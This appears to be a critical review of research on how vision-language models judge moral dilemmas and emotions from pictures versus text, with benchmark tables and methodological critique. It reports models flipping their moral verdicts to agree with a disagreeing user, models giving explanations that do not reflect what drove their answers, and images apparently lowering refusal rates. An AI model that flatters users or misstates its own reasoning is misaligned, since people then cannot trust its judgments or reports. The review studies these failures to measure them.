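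Experiments with people give mixed evidence on whether pictures make moral decisions more deontological or more utilitarian. *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* reports that people with a more visual way of thinking made more deontological judgments, apparently because they pictured the victim more than the people saved. By contrast, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, found a general trend towards utilitarian choices in virtual reality. *Virtual Morality* reports that 10% of participants approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to save others when they read about it, but 63.3% pushed him in virtual reality. Virtual reality also asks people to act instead of giving an opinion, so the difference isn't purely visual. Participants in virtual reality still took the number of lives into account. In one of the reviewed studies, 96% chose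 to save ten people even though one would die.

The claim about careful reasoning is also doubtful because the prompts allowed no written reasoning in any mode. A model can still do a lot of computation before it answers "yes" or "no", but the experiment doesn't show that this computation is more deliberate for text. Reasoning also doesn't seem to change moral answers much. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 written scenarios to five newer models with reasoning on and off (or, for one model, at its lowest setting instead of off). The verdict changed in only 1–9% of scenarios, depending on the model. Some of the models reasoned very briefly, so longer reasoning might have had more effect.

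Yang and colleagues cite Gemini's lower refusal rate with images as evidence that images bypass safety training. On the Interaction subset, the rate fell from 0.55% with text to 0.06% with images, or from about 56 refusals to 6 among 10,240 samples. Refusals this rare can't explain much of the models' behaviour. Gemini was also the model whose sensitivity to numbers held up best.

Images don't always make models more willing to do harm, either. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ABHBench*, used a scene from the video game *Detroit: Become Human* in which an android must decide whether to shoot another android in exchange for information that could protect people. They kept the dilemma as text and added screenshots or dialogue:

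| Model | Chose to shoot, text only | With screenshots | With dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.3% | 40.2% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

Adding screenshots also lowered the rate for the other four models, though one model's rate fell only from 28.8% to 27.4%. Dialogue alone had about the same effect as screenshots on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the extra context may matter more than whether it is visual. This comparison covers a single dilemma with an android victim and doesn't test sensitivity to numbers, but it counts against a general rule that images weaken a model's reluctance to harm.

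A simpler description of most of the MDS results is that models make less use of the information in a dilemma when it comes as a picture. That would shrink the effects of numbers, intention and character traits towards zero. It doesn't explain why self-benefit went from slightly discouraging LLaVA to clearly encouraging it, since weakening an effect wouldn't reverse it.

### Reading from the image

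The models may use less of the information partly because they have to read it from the picture. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images of black text on a white background. Qwen3-VL-8B, which Yang and colleagues also tested, solved 93.56% of a set of school maths problems given as text and 30.71% of the same problems given as images. When it transcribed the image first and then answered from the transcript, it solved 94.77%. MDS shows the same pattern, with answers in text mode resembling those in caption mode but not those in image mode. The pattern can evidently occur even when the picture contains nothing to distract the model.

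But the maths result probably exaggerates the problem for MDS. Sun and colleagues trace most of the gap to missing working. Qwen3-VL-8B's maths answers averaged 617 characters with text and 32 with images. In MDS, the models gave one-word answers in every mode, so there was no written working to lose. MDS also requires little calculation, such as comparing 7 deaths with 70. On multiple-choice science questions, which need less calculation than the maths ones, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 91.72% with text and 91.04% with images.

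Yang and colleagues checked reading directly by having each model transcribe the pictures. They say that every model's transcripts were more than 95% similar to the original text, but their detailed results don't fully support this:

| Subset | LLaMA-3.2-90B | GPT-4o-mini | LLaVA-v1.6-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 98.95% | 99.12% | 95.05% |
| Single Feature | 98.09% | 95.06% | 97.25% |
| Interaction | 84.38% | 67.27% | 94.28% |

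The low scores include cases where a model refused to transcribe. All six models passed in the Quantity subset, so a general inability to read the pictures doesn't explain LLaMA's flat response to numbers. A high similarity score can still hide an important mistake. Dropping one character from a 400-character description can turn 70 deaths into 7 while leaving the similarity at about 99.9%.

Even a perfect transcript doesn't show that a model uses the text equally well in both forms. van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, kept only questions that a model had transcribed perfectly, then gave it each question as text, as an image and as a mixture. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer all three times for 71.3% of the questions. Qwen2.5-VL did so for 64.6% in its 7B version and 84.7% in its 32B version. These were ordinary knowledge and maths questions, so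 the larger Qwen model's advantage in MDS may also have little to do with morality. (Size isn't sufficient, since LLaMA has 90 billion parameters and still lost nearly all of its sensitivity.)

Other results suggest that difficulty reading the text isn't the whole explanation. In *TokenSwap* (2026), replacing words in a question with natural images lowered accuracy much more than replacing them with pictures of the same words. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) reports that large, clear lettering can almost remove the difference in performance between typed and pictured text. If the writing in MDS is clear enough, the scene around it could be interfering instead.

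The obvious control is to put the same paragraph on a plain background, in the same lettering, with no scene. If LLaMA still ignored the numbers, reading would be the likely cause, and if its sensitivity returned, the scene would be. Yang and colleagues report no such condition. (A new test that separates stakes from looks will need this control as well as captions.)

It would also help to repeat the experiment with current models, since the six it tested are now well behind the best. Newer models tend to handle text in images better. GPT-5.2, for instance, solved 96.51% of Sun and colleagues' maths problems as images and 95.83% as text. But *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) describes models that accept several kinds of input and still often answer differently when the same information arrives in another form.

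### Stakes in the scene, stakes in the writing

MDS tests much more thoroughly than the norm ratings could whether answers change with the stakes, but it hardly tests whether they stay the same when only the look changes. All the pictures have the same video-game style, and no experiment changes the lighting, the scene's colours or the vantage point while keeping the stakes fixed. So although LLaMA's flat response shows that the model made little use of the numbers, it doesn't show that the model relied on surface features instead.

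The random backgrounds could have partly tested whether the models rely on how a picture looks. Yang and colleagues report that answers were less consistent across repeated trials with images, which they take as a sign that irrelevant visual details affect the models. The inconsistency would be some evidence of reliance on looks if the backgrounds differed between repeats. But they describe the repeated inputs as identical, and if so, the inconsistency must have another source.

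It is also unclear how much of the stakes a viewer could learn from the picture alone. A drawing can show five figures on one track and one on the other, but it can't easily show a 50% risk of death or a promised bonus, and the characters' wealth, health and education appear only in the text. Yang and colleagues checked the pictures by having Gemini caption them and confirming that the captions used different vocabulary for different moral concerns. But their prompt told Gemini to use the text as well as the picture, so the vocabulary may have come from the text. Because the picture and the text always describe the same dilemma, the results can't show which one a model used for its answer. The MM-SCALE dataset addresses this problem.

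## MM-SCALE: whether a moral verdict rests on the picture or the words

In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) paired the same picture with several written actions, whereas the Moral Dilemma Simulation always changed the number of lives at stake in the picture and the writing together. Park and colleagues also asked people whether the picture or the words had decided their judgment, and compared the answers with the evidence that models use.

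### One picture, several actions

The dataset has 8,444 AI-generated pictures and 21,977 written actions, about 2.6 per picture. Park and colleagues started from Commonsense NormBank, a text collection of everyday social situations. They dropped the situations that a language model classified as impossible to depict, and generated pictures of the rest with Stable Diffusion 1.5 or DALL·E 3. One picture comes with three actions: returning something stolen, letting a former thief back in, and feeling guilty about a theft.

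Three American or British crowdworkers rated each action from 1 (morally unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable) and said what had decided their rating. They chose "text" if the written action was enough, "image" if they needed the picture to interpret it, and "both" if the judgment came from the combination. The majority answer was "image" for 47% of actions, "both" for 35% and "text" for 18%. "Image" and "both" are hard to tell apart, since the action is always described in words.

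People can be wrong about why they gave a rating, and one of the paper's checks gives some cause for doubt. Park and colleagues compared the new ratings with the original NormBank labels, which describe the text alone. Ratings moved away from those labels about equally often in all three groups. If the pictures had decided the "image" ratings, those ratings should have moved more often than the "text" ratings did. Having people rate the same actions with and without the picture would be a more direct check.

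### Water from a stranger

In Park and colleagues' main example, the picture shows a visibly overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight. One written action is accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger after feeling overheated, and another is pressuring someone to drink from an opened bottle. People rate the first as neutral and say they used both the picture and the text. In the second, the word "pressuring" conveys the harmful intent, so the text is enough to judge the action.

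Park and colleagues then imagine a model that ranks accepting the water below pressuring someone to drink. Both actions go with the same picture, so how it looks can't alone explain the difference in ranking. The model may have reacted to the words "stranger" and "opened bottle", which suggest a spiked drink, and failed to use the evidence in the picture that this stranger means to help.

A model can also get the order right for a bad reason. Suppose it ignores the picture and rates accepting the water as neutral because accepting water is usually harmless. Its answer matches people's. If we keep the sentence but use a picture of the stranger dropping a tablet into the bottle, people's answer should change and the model's will not. Its first answer was correct only because the picture happened to agree with what the words suggested. A correct verdict from the wrong source is therefore a failure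 in the same way that a shortcut is. (Ignoring the picture costs nothing when the words really do settle the matter.)

### How the models scored

Park and colleagues tested six models on three tasks. In the first, the model rated each action from 1 to 5. Every model scored about 0.94 or 0.95 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. Park and colleagues warn that this overstates how well the models did, and a small example shows by how much. If people rate two actions 4 and 2, a model that puts them in the wrong order still scores, in the simplest version of NDCG,

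(2 + 4/1.585) / (4 + 2/1.585) = 4.52 / 5.26 = 0.86.

Tossing a coin would average 0.93. The models' ratings were also off by an average of 1.16 to 1.63 points, while always answering "4" would be off by only about one point, judging by the spread of ratings in the whole dataset.

The second task uses pairs of actions that share a picture and whose average human ratings differ by at least one point. A model scores 1 if it gives the higher rating to the action people prefer, and 0.5 for a tie. A model that based its ratings only on the picture would tie every pair and score 0.5, the same as guessing. Brightness and composition alone therefore can't raise a score above chance on this task, whereas they could when researchers compared models with norm ratings.

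| Model | All pairs | Pairs where text decided both ratings | Pairs where "image" decided one and "both" the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.44 |

A single human rater, scored against the other two, got 0.72. Asking models to reason in writing first didn't reliably help. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B to 0.62, the best result of any model, but lowered Claude to 0.53. Reasoning led several models to use fewer points on the scale, which produced more ties.

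Every model did 4 to 12 percentage points worse when the two ratings in a pair rested on different kinds of evidence. Park and colleagues conclude that models struggle to combine picture and text. That may be true, but it seems to be only part of the problem. The models scored just 0.56 to 0.69 even on the pairs in the middle column, where people needed only the words, so a failure to use the picture can't be the main reason for their mistakes. Perhaps the human ratings are hard to predict from any evidence. The scores below 0.5 in the last column are uncertain, because the margins of error are wide (0.28 to 0.53 for Claude).

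### Whether the explanations depend on the picture

For the third task, models explained their ratings, and GPT-4o judged which evidence each explanation relied on. An explanation counted as relying on the picture only if the verdict would plausibly change without the picture. When people had answered "image" or "both", 54% to 79% of each model's explanations didn't rely on the picture. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, although it almost never based a verdict on visual details it had made up. These rates are rough, since GPT-4o agreed with human checkers on 71.5% of explanations, and Claude's rate was 55% in a separate comparison on 500 actions.

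Park and colleagues also removed the evidence that each explanation relied on and asked the model for a new rating. When the explanation relied on the picture, replacing the picture with a grey patch changed the rating in 31% to 44% of cases, so most ratings stayed exactly the same. When the explanation relied on the text, replacing the action with a generic placeholder changed the rating in 49% to 63% of cases. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the placeholder leaves no action to judge.

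A grey patch removes both how the picture looks and what is at stake in it, so even when the rating changed, the test can't show which of the two mattered.

### Moral tests with no caption

Other researchers have tested models on pictures without any description of the action. *MORALISE* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of photographs from Pinterest, Reddit and Google searches, covering 13 moral topics such as harm, loyalty and respect. In about half of the examples the violation is in a caption, and in the rest it is in the picture alone. Twelve annotators labelled every example, and Lin and colleagues kept those on which at least ten agreed. Across both halves, GPT-4o's judgments of right and wrong were 87% accurate on average, compared with 94.1% for the majority vote of eight volunteers. Models did better when the violation was in the caption.

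MM-MoralBench turns each moral scenario into a prompt describing the place and the characters, generates an image from it with Stable Diffusion 3.0, and adds a line of dialogue in a speech bubble.

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, tested 13 models on 1,264 caption-free photographs from Moralise and 600 pictures from MM-MoralBench. They chose MM-MoralBench pictures that seemed to make sense without the accompanying text, and half of these showed something morally wrong. If those pictures still have their speech bubbles, though, the models may have been able to use the words in them.

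The published counts imply that Qwen-VL-Max judged about 78% of the Moralise photographs correctly and InternVL3.5-38B about 61%. On MM-MoralBench, most models scored below 50%. Difficult pictures should push a model's accuracy towards 50% on a balanced test, not well below it. Qwen2-VL-2B called 44% of the acceptable pictures wrong but only 10% of the wrong ones, so its accuracy was about 33%. On Moralise, it was right in about 71% of the cases where it gave a definite answer. The low scores could come from a mix-up in the labels or answer options, or from a selection of pictures in which the wrong acts look more innocent than the acceptable ones. Until the cause is known, accuracy on these 600 pictures is weak evidence about moral judgment.

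### When the user disagrees

Rabby and colleagues' main interest was sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. After a model had judged a picture, they showed it the same picture again, told it that they disagreed, and asked for a new verdict. The table gives the share of verdicts that reversed:

| Model | Moralise | MM-MoralBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 6.2% |
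| Qwen-VL-Max | 18.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 47.9% | 73.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.6% | 60.8% |
| Average of eight open models | 33.5% | 42.9% |
| Average of five proprietary models | 7.3% | 16.4% |

InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy on Moralise fell from about 61% to 52%. A gentler follow-up, tried with four models on 130 Moralise pictures, changed almost no verdicts.

Not all of these reversals are sycophancy. After the user disagreed, Qwen2-VL-2B called almost every picture morally wrong, including those it had already called wrong, so in those cases it kept its verdict despite the objection. The table also leaves out undecided answers, which makes GPT-4o look better than it should. On Moralise, its share of undecided answers rose from 22% to 45% after the user objected.

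Since the picture stays the same, neither how it looks nor what happens to the people in it can explain why a model reverses its verdict. The results show that pressure from the user can outweigh whatever the model took from the picture, but they don't show what the model took from it.

### Were the wrong and acceptable pictures matched for look?

Moralise has nearly equal numbers of wrong and acceptable examples in each topic. This prevents a model from scoring well by always answering "wrong", but it doesn't make the two groups look alike. Lin and colleagues say the test covers visually similar situations, but they describe no procedure for matching the pictures. A web search for cruelty to dogs may return grainy phone pictures, while a search for kindness to dogs may return professional portraits. Keeping only the examples that annotators agree on could increase this visual difference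 if the clearest examples are also the most stereotyped.

Image generators may give morally wrong scenarios different colours and lighting from acceptable ones, as they may have done for different emotions in Xing and colleagues' generated scenes. Rabby and colleagues balanced their selection from MM-MoralBench by moral category and verdict, but they don't report matching the images by how they look.

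MoralCLIP has a similar problem in its training data. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, retrained CLIP so that pictures and captions with similar moral labels would have similar features. For each picture and caption, the added part of the training penalises the squared difference between the similarity of their features and

2 × (labels they share / labels that either has) − 1.

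This target is 1 when all the labels match and −1 when none do.

The labels come originally from the Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID), for which Crone, Bode and colleagues collected 820,525 judgments of 2,941 photographs from 2,716 people. SMID covers a wide range of morally good, bad and neutral content, but it doesn't pair each bad scene with a good one that looks similar. Condez and colleagues trained a classifier on SMID and used it to label pictures from two larger collections, ImageNet and LAION. Those pictures make up 84% of MoralCLIP's 15,000 training images. If the classifier had learned that dark pictures tend to be immoral, it would have passed this on to the new labels. All 1,997 LAION pictures are morally neutral, so anything typical of LAION's web images predicts "neutral".

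Some versions of MoralCLIP were trained on copies of the pictures with altered colours and crops but the same moral labels. This should reduce their reliance on colour, but not on setting or camera angle.

| Pictures | Origin | Matched for look? |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SCALE | AI-generated | Yes between actions that share a picture, no between pictures |
| Moralise | Web photographs | No matching reported |
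| MM-MoralBench | AI-generated | No matching reported |
| MoralCLIP's training set | SMID, ImageNet and LAION | No, and the source of a picture partly predicts its label |

Even MM-SCALE doesn't control for differences between pictures. The distribution of acceptability ratings differs by up to 15.7 percentage points between the Stable Diffusion and DALL·E pictures, so a generator's style carries some information about the likely rating.

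When the two groups of pictures aren't matched, high accuracy doesn't show that a model understood what was being done to anyone. *MoralNet* (2025) reports that image content is enough to predict the category of people's moral ratings, but that content could be a raised fist or a dingy alley. Mistakes are ambiguous too, since a model may misjudge a brightly lit theft because it relied on the lighting or because it failed to recognize the theft. A first step would be to measure how well simple image properties predict the moral labels in each set, as Redies and colleagues did for norm ratings.

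Rabby and colleagues did make small changes to how pictures look, but their aim was to protect verdicts from user pressure. They had models judge five versions of each case without the earlier conversation, and took a majority vote. One version kept the original picture and reworded the question. In the others, the picture was slightly cropped, mirrored, rotated by 5 degrees or given 5% more contrast. On Moralise, the final verdict differed from the first for only 2% to 7% of pictures, depending on the model. Verdicts therefore seem fairly stable under such slight changes, although the vote can hide different verdicts on individual versions. The edits were too small to show whether a larger change, such as making a gloomy street sunny, would alter the verdict.

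## CogEmo-Bench: asking a model for the appraisals behind an emotion

Park and colleagues compared the evidence behind models' moral verdicts with the evidence people used. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Surface to Depth*, go further by scoring the appraisals a model gives when it explains someone's emotion. Their benchmark, CogEmo-Bench, uses short video clips, with questions about the person in the clip rather than the viewer. They conclude that a model can name emotions well without understanding why they arise. They found a wide gap between naming and explaining emotions, but much of it seems to come from the scoring method.

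### From description to appraisal

Li and colleagues started with 115,595 clips from MER2025, a collection of videos with sound and subtitles. They annotated the clips in two stages, to keep what someone can see and hear separate from what it means:

1. Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts video and sound, describes the scene, the face and the voice. Its prompt forbids emotion words.
2. GPT-5.4 reads the description and writes a paragraph that covers six dimensions, with evidence for each. The paragraph ends with one of eight labels: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, anxiety, disgust, contempt or neutral.

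Four of the dimensions are close to classical appraisal variables: goal congruence, coping potential, accountability (who or what is responsible) and future expectancy (what the person thinks will happen next). The other two are arousal and action tendency, such as an urge to confront someone or withdraw. Appraisal theorists usually treat these as parts of the emotional response, not as evaluations of the event.

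Five researchers rated 1,000 of the descriptions, which averaged above 4 out of 5 for accuracy, completeness and objectivity. Three hundred trained volunteers checked about a third of the appraisal paragraphs against the original clips. A paragraph passed unchanged if the volunteers agreed with its emotion label and at least four of its six dimensions. Those that didn't pass were corrected and reviewed again. The result was CogEmo-40K, with 38,532 training examples, and a separate test set of 1,008 clips with about 6,000 reference appraisals.

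Li and colleagues call these references human-verified, but a paragraph could pass even if the volunteers disagreed with two of its dimensions. The volunteers also judged text that GPT-5.4 had already written, which may have influenced how they interpreted the clip.

Observers may not be able to recover someone's appraisals. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, asked people to share social media posts with pictures and to rate 21 appraisals of the event behind each post. Other people tried to reconstruct those ratings for 1,440 posts. Their errors were about as large as if they had always guessed the average rating for each appraisal, although they did better on some, including whether the event was pleasant and supported the author's goals. A video clip may reveal more than a post, but agreement among observers doesn't show how the person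 in it saw the event.

### How the score works

To test a model, Li and colleagues ask it to explain the emotion of the person in a clip. A second model, Qwen3.5-9B, sorts the explanation into the six dimensions without adding anything. For each dimension, an embedding model then turns the sorted passage and the matching reference into two lists of numbers. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is higher when the texts are more alike. If only one text is empty, the score is zero. If both are empty, the clip doesn't count for that dimension.

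Averaging over clips gives one score per dimension. The Appraisal Evidence Quality Score (AEQS) is the average of the six, multiplied by 100. For GPT-5.2, in the order goal congruence, coping, accountability, future expectancy, arousal and action tendency, this is

(55.89 + 56.78 + 53.36 + 48.37 + 70.34 + 53.07) / 6 = 56.30.

The table compares some of the models on this score and on naming the emotion. Li and colleagues trained CogEmo-MoE, their own 3.1-billion-parameter model, on CogEmo-40K. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the eight labels.

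| Model | Input besides the transcript | AEQS | Accuracy on the emotion | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogEmo-MoE | Video and sound | 70.60 | 71.43% | 57.17% |
| GPT-5.2 | Video | 56.30 | 46.33% | 36.92% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Video | 49.50 | 57.04% | 46.29% |
| Qwen3-Omni | Video and sound | 46.12 | 63.10% | 52.19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Video and sound | 36.30 | 59.13% | 45.99% |
| Emotion-LLaMA | Video and sound | 20.27 | 43.75% | 25.90% |
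| VideoChat-Flash | Video | 2.69 | 55.36% | 39.11% |

GPT-5.2 gives the best appraisals of any model except CogEmo-MoE but names the emotion correctly less than half the time. VideoChat-Flash names it correctly more often than GPT-5.2 despite giving almost no appraisals. Li and colleagues infer that models can match surface cues, such as a frown, to emotion labels without reasoning about the situation. They compare this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's body language.

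Accuracy probably understates how well GPT-5.2 names emotions. Because 43.8% of the test clips are neutral, a model that always answered "neutral" would be 43.8% accurate, which is close to GPT-5.2's accuracy. The same model would score about 8% on macro-F1. VideoChat-Flash leads GPT-5.2 by 9 points in accuracy but by 2 in macro-F1. GPT-5.2 may often label neutral clips as emotional. In one published example, it describes a woman making a polite apology as anxious.

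### Short answers score close to zero

The prompt for general-purpose models asks them to explain why the person may feel this way but doesn't mention the six dimensions. A model that answers briefly therefore gets zero for every dimension it leaves out, even if it could have addressed that dimension.

We can estimate how much this matters for VideoChat-Flash. If a model's output covers a dimension in a share *p* of the clips, and those answers have an average similarity of *s* to the references, its score on that dimension is 100 × *p* × *s* (assuming the reference is never empty). If VideoChat-Flash's answers had an average similarity of 0.56, in line with GPT-5.2's overall score of 56, its score of 2.69 would put *p* at 2.69 / 56, or about 5%. It probably left most dimensions out about 95% of the time, so its low score is little evidence of how well it would appraise the situation if asked.

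Gemini 3.6 Flash similarly scored 72 on arousal, higher than GPT-5.2, but only 23 to 31 on coping, accountability, future expectancy and action tendency. The low scores may only mean that it didn't mention these appraisals. Emotion-LLaMA, a model specialised for emotion, earned more than half of its total from arousal. SECap, another specialised model, scored 12.26 when prompted to describe the speaker's emotional state in one sentence.

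Naming the six dimensions in the prompt would make the comparison fairer. It would also help to report separately how often a model mentions each dimension and how good its answers are.

### Training on the same format

CogEmo-MoE has the opposite advantage. It was trained on paragraphs that cover all six dimensions in a fixed order, and the same procedure produced the references its answers are compared with. Those paragraphs rely on stock phrases. For example, "clear articulation" appears in the coping part of 58% of the paragraphs for neutral, 53% for contempt and 43% for anger. CogEmo-MoE beats GPT-5.2 by 21 points on coping but by only 4 on goal congruence, the dimension closest to what is at stake for the person.

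The best evidence that the score depends heavily on format comes from Li and colleagues' own tests with part of the input missing:

| Input to CogEmo-MoE | AEQS | Accuracy on the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Video, sound and transcript | 70.60 | 71.43% |
| Sound and transcript | 70.17 | 63.59% |
| Video and transcript | 70.03 | 62.70% |

Without the video, CogEmo-MoE can't see the person's face, and its accuracy falls by 8 points. Its appraisal score falls by less than half a point. If the score mainly measured how well a model appraises the evidence, losing that much evidence should lower it more. (The transcript remains in every condition and could support some of the appraisals.)

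Training on appraisals may still help models name emotions. Li and colleagues trained one model on appraisals and another on ordinary emotion descriptions of the same 115,595 clips, then tested both on nine other datasets. The appraisal version averaged 69.95 and the other 68.91, so any benefit was small.

### Similar wording can have the opposite meaning

Cosine similarity is a poor measure of whether two appraisals agree, because a small change in wording can reverse the meaning, as in "she feels able to cope" and "she feels unable to cope." According to *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), text encoders give high similarity scores to sentence pairs such as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school."

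*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) reports a small audit of a deployed check meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same thing. The check caught none of 56 changes that broke the meaning. One change, from "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", had a similarity of 0.96. Some embedding models did much better when Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared as many words with the original. The audit didn't include Qwen3-Embedding, which Li and colleagues used, so their scores may suffer less from this problem.

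In one example from Li and colleagues, a woman testifies that somebody comforted her. The reference paragraph describes a tightened jaw and "high activation", while CogEmo-MoE's describes a relaxed face and "low arousal". Both conclude that she feels fear, but Li and colleagues list high arousal among the dimensions that the model identified correctly. In another example, the published part of the model's output repeats the reference word for word. That could be a mistake in preparing the example, or the model may have seen the reference in training.

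Researchers could test how much the score depends on meaning by comparing each reference with a version that reverses its appraisals, and with references for other clips. Li and colleagues report neither comparison, but if either gave a similarity near 0.7, CogEmo-MoE's score of 70.60 would mean very little.

### Appraisals inferred from faces and voices

The clips centre on people speaking, and the annotation process strengthens that focus. The first prompt requests only one or two sentences about the scene, but detailed descriptions of ten aspects of the face and seven of the voice. GPT-5.4 then infers the appraisals from that text, often treating a relaxed jaw or clear speech as evidence that someone can cope.

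In appraisal theory, an event leads to an appraisal, which contributes to the emotion and its expression. Here GPT-5.4 works backwards from the expression, so its appraisals may do little more than describe the face again. Li and colleagues found that a text classifier could identify the emotion label from the paragraphs 92% of the time, even without their concluding sentences. They take this as a sign that the appraisals fit the emotions. But GPT-5.4 wrote the appraisals and the label together, so it may have picked a label from the face and written appraisals to match.

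Information about the event comes largely from the dialogue, so a good score wouldn't show that a model can tell from a photograph of an accident what it means for the person lying in the road. The benchmark also doesn't vary colour, lighting or vantage point, so it can't show whether these affect a model's answers. The "surface cues" that concern Li and colleagues are mostly expressions and tones of voice, which are features of the person rather than of the picture.

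### Do stated reasons match what drives the answer?

Even a correct appraisal might not be what led the model to its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer, and plausible if it sounds right. CogEmo-Bench measures something closer to plausibility. GPT-5.2 could choose an emotion from a facial expression and then write a sensible appraisal to justify it, while VideoChat-Flash could use information about the situation without mentioning it.

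*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests whether explanations are faithful by removing one object from each of several thousand photographs. It measures how much each removal shifted the answer probabilities of eight open VLMs, and whether the models' explanations mentioned the object. If the explanations were faithful, the objects whose removal shifted the probabilities most should have been mentioned most often. The correlation between shift and mention was weak, averaging 0.20 and 0.13 on the two datasets when models explained their reasoning before answering, and 0.30 and 0.26 when they explained afterwards. Even faithful explanations would probably score below 1, because an object is either mentioned or not, while the size of the shift varies. In a smaller test that recoloured an object instead of removing it, the averages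 were only 0.09 and 0.14.

Models are especially unlikely to mention visual influences on their answers. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added irrelevant cues to questions about which of two objects was closer to the camera. The cues were either textual, such as a hint, or visual, such as a thicker box around one object. Models trained to reason by reinforcement learning were more likely than other models to mention the cues that misled them, but even they mentioned visual cues less often than textual ones.

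Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, found that a model can mention a misleading cue and still follow it. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour of polygons and added marks endorsing a wrong answer to the pictures. On 50 pictures that the model had judged correctly without the marks, it chose the wrong answer 44 times, and 40 of those explanations didn't mention the marks. When they added a written hint for the same wrong answer, the model chose it 49 times. It mentioned at least one of the cues in all but 6 cases, but 35 of its explanations mentioned only the written hint. The marks alone misled Qwen3.5-9B on only 8 of 48 pictures, but misled InternVL3.5-8B on 31 of 33.

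Models also break rules they have just stated. *When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much of an object must be a certain colour for the object to count as that colour. The models then named the colours of partly coloured drawings. GPT-5-mini gave a threshold of 50%, described an apple as mostly white, and still called it red. It broke its own rule in nearly 60% of cases involving objects with a typical colour. The 173 human participants seemed to break their rules too, but mainly because people overestimate how much of a drawing is coloured. GPT-5-mini estimated the proportion accurately, so its learned association between apples and red apparently overrode both the picture and the rule.

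There is less evidence on explanations of emotion. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, trained a small language model to explain emotions by naming facial movements, such as a raised cheek. When they removed the internal signal for a movement, the model stopped naming it only 6% of the time. It seemed to rely instead on which movements usually go together and which emotion it was explaining. After the researchers tied each word directly to its signal, the model stopped naming the movement 62% of the time.

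These experiments mostly used small or medium-sized open models, and none included a question about how things were going for someone in a scene. Stronger models may be more faithful. Nemitz and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 followed its own rule 5 percentage points less often for objects with a typical colour than for plain shapes. For the other four models, the gap was 25 to 32 points. But the moral explanations that Claude Opus 4.7 gave in MM-SCALE often didn't depend on the picture.

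## Visual Persuasion: changing the look while keeping the subject

*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) made large changes to the look of its pictures, whereas Rabby and colleagues changed their moral pictures only slightly. It gave pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates new lighting, backgrounds and framing, and VLMs became far more likely to choose them. People's choices shifted by a similar amount. But many of the edits also changed what the pictures showed, and none of the pictures showed anyone being harmed or helped.

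### Choices between edited pictures

Cherep and colleagues used 100 pictures for each of four tasks: buying a product, choosing a house, booking a hotel and hiring someone. They compared three versions of each picture:

- the original;
- a version made in one step by an image editor, which they told to make the subject more appealing but keep it unchanged;
- a version made over many rounds, in which Gemini 3 Flash compared candidate pictures and explained its choice, and a language model turned the explanation into new editing instructions.

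A person can see all of these changes, unlike the noise-like images that other researchers optimise pixel by pixel.

Nine VLMs then chose between pairs of pictures that showed different items, such as two hotels. Cherep and colleagues treat these choices as evidence of a latent visual utility, a hidden score *U* that the model behaves as if it gave each picture. The probability of choosing picture *a* over picture *b* depends on the gap between their scores:

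P(a chosen over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(a) − U(b)))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The score summarises choices made under one instruction, without explaining them or implying that the model feels anything.

### How far the choices moved

The table shows each version's win rate, averaged over the four tasks, for the most successful of three repeated-editing methods. Each row adds up to about 150% because every version appears in two of the three match-ups.

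| Who chose | Original | One edit | Repeated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-VL 235B | 22.4% | 57.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.6% | 56.5% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.5% | 53.2% | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.3% | 53.3% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28.4% | 56.1% | 69.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29.0% | 54.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.4% | 56.4% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.4% | 53.6% | 67.7% |
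| GPT-5.2 | 32.6% | 56.8% | 67.3% |
| People | 28.9% | 58.8% | 66.3% |

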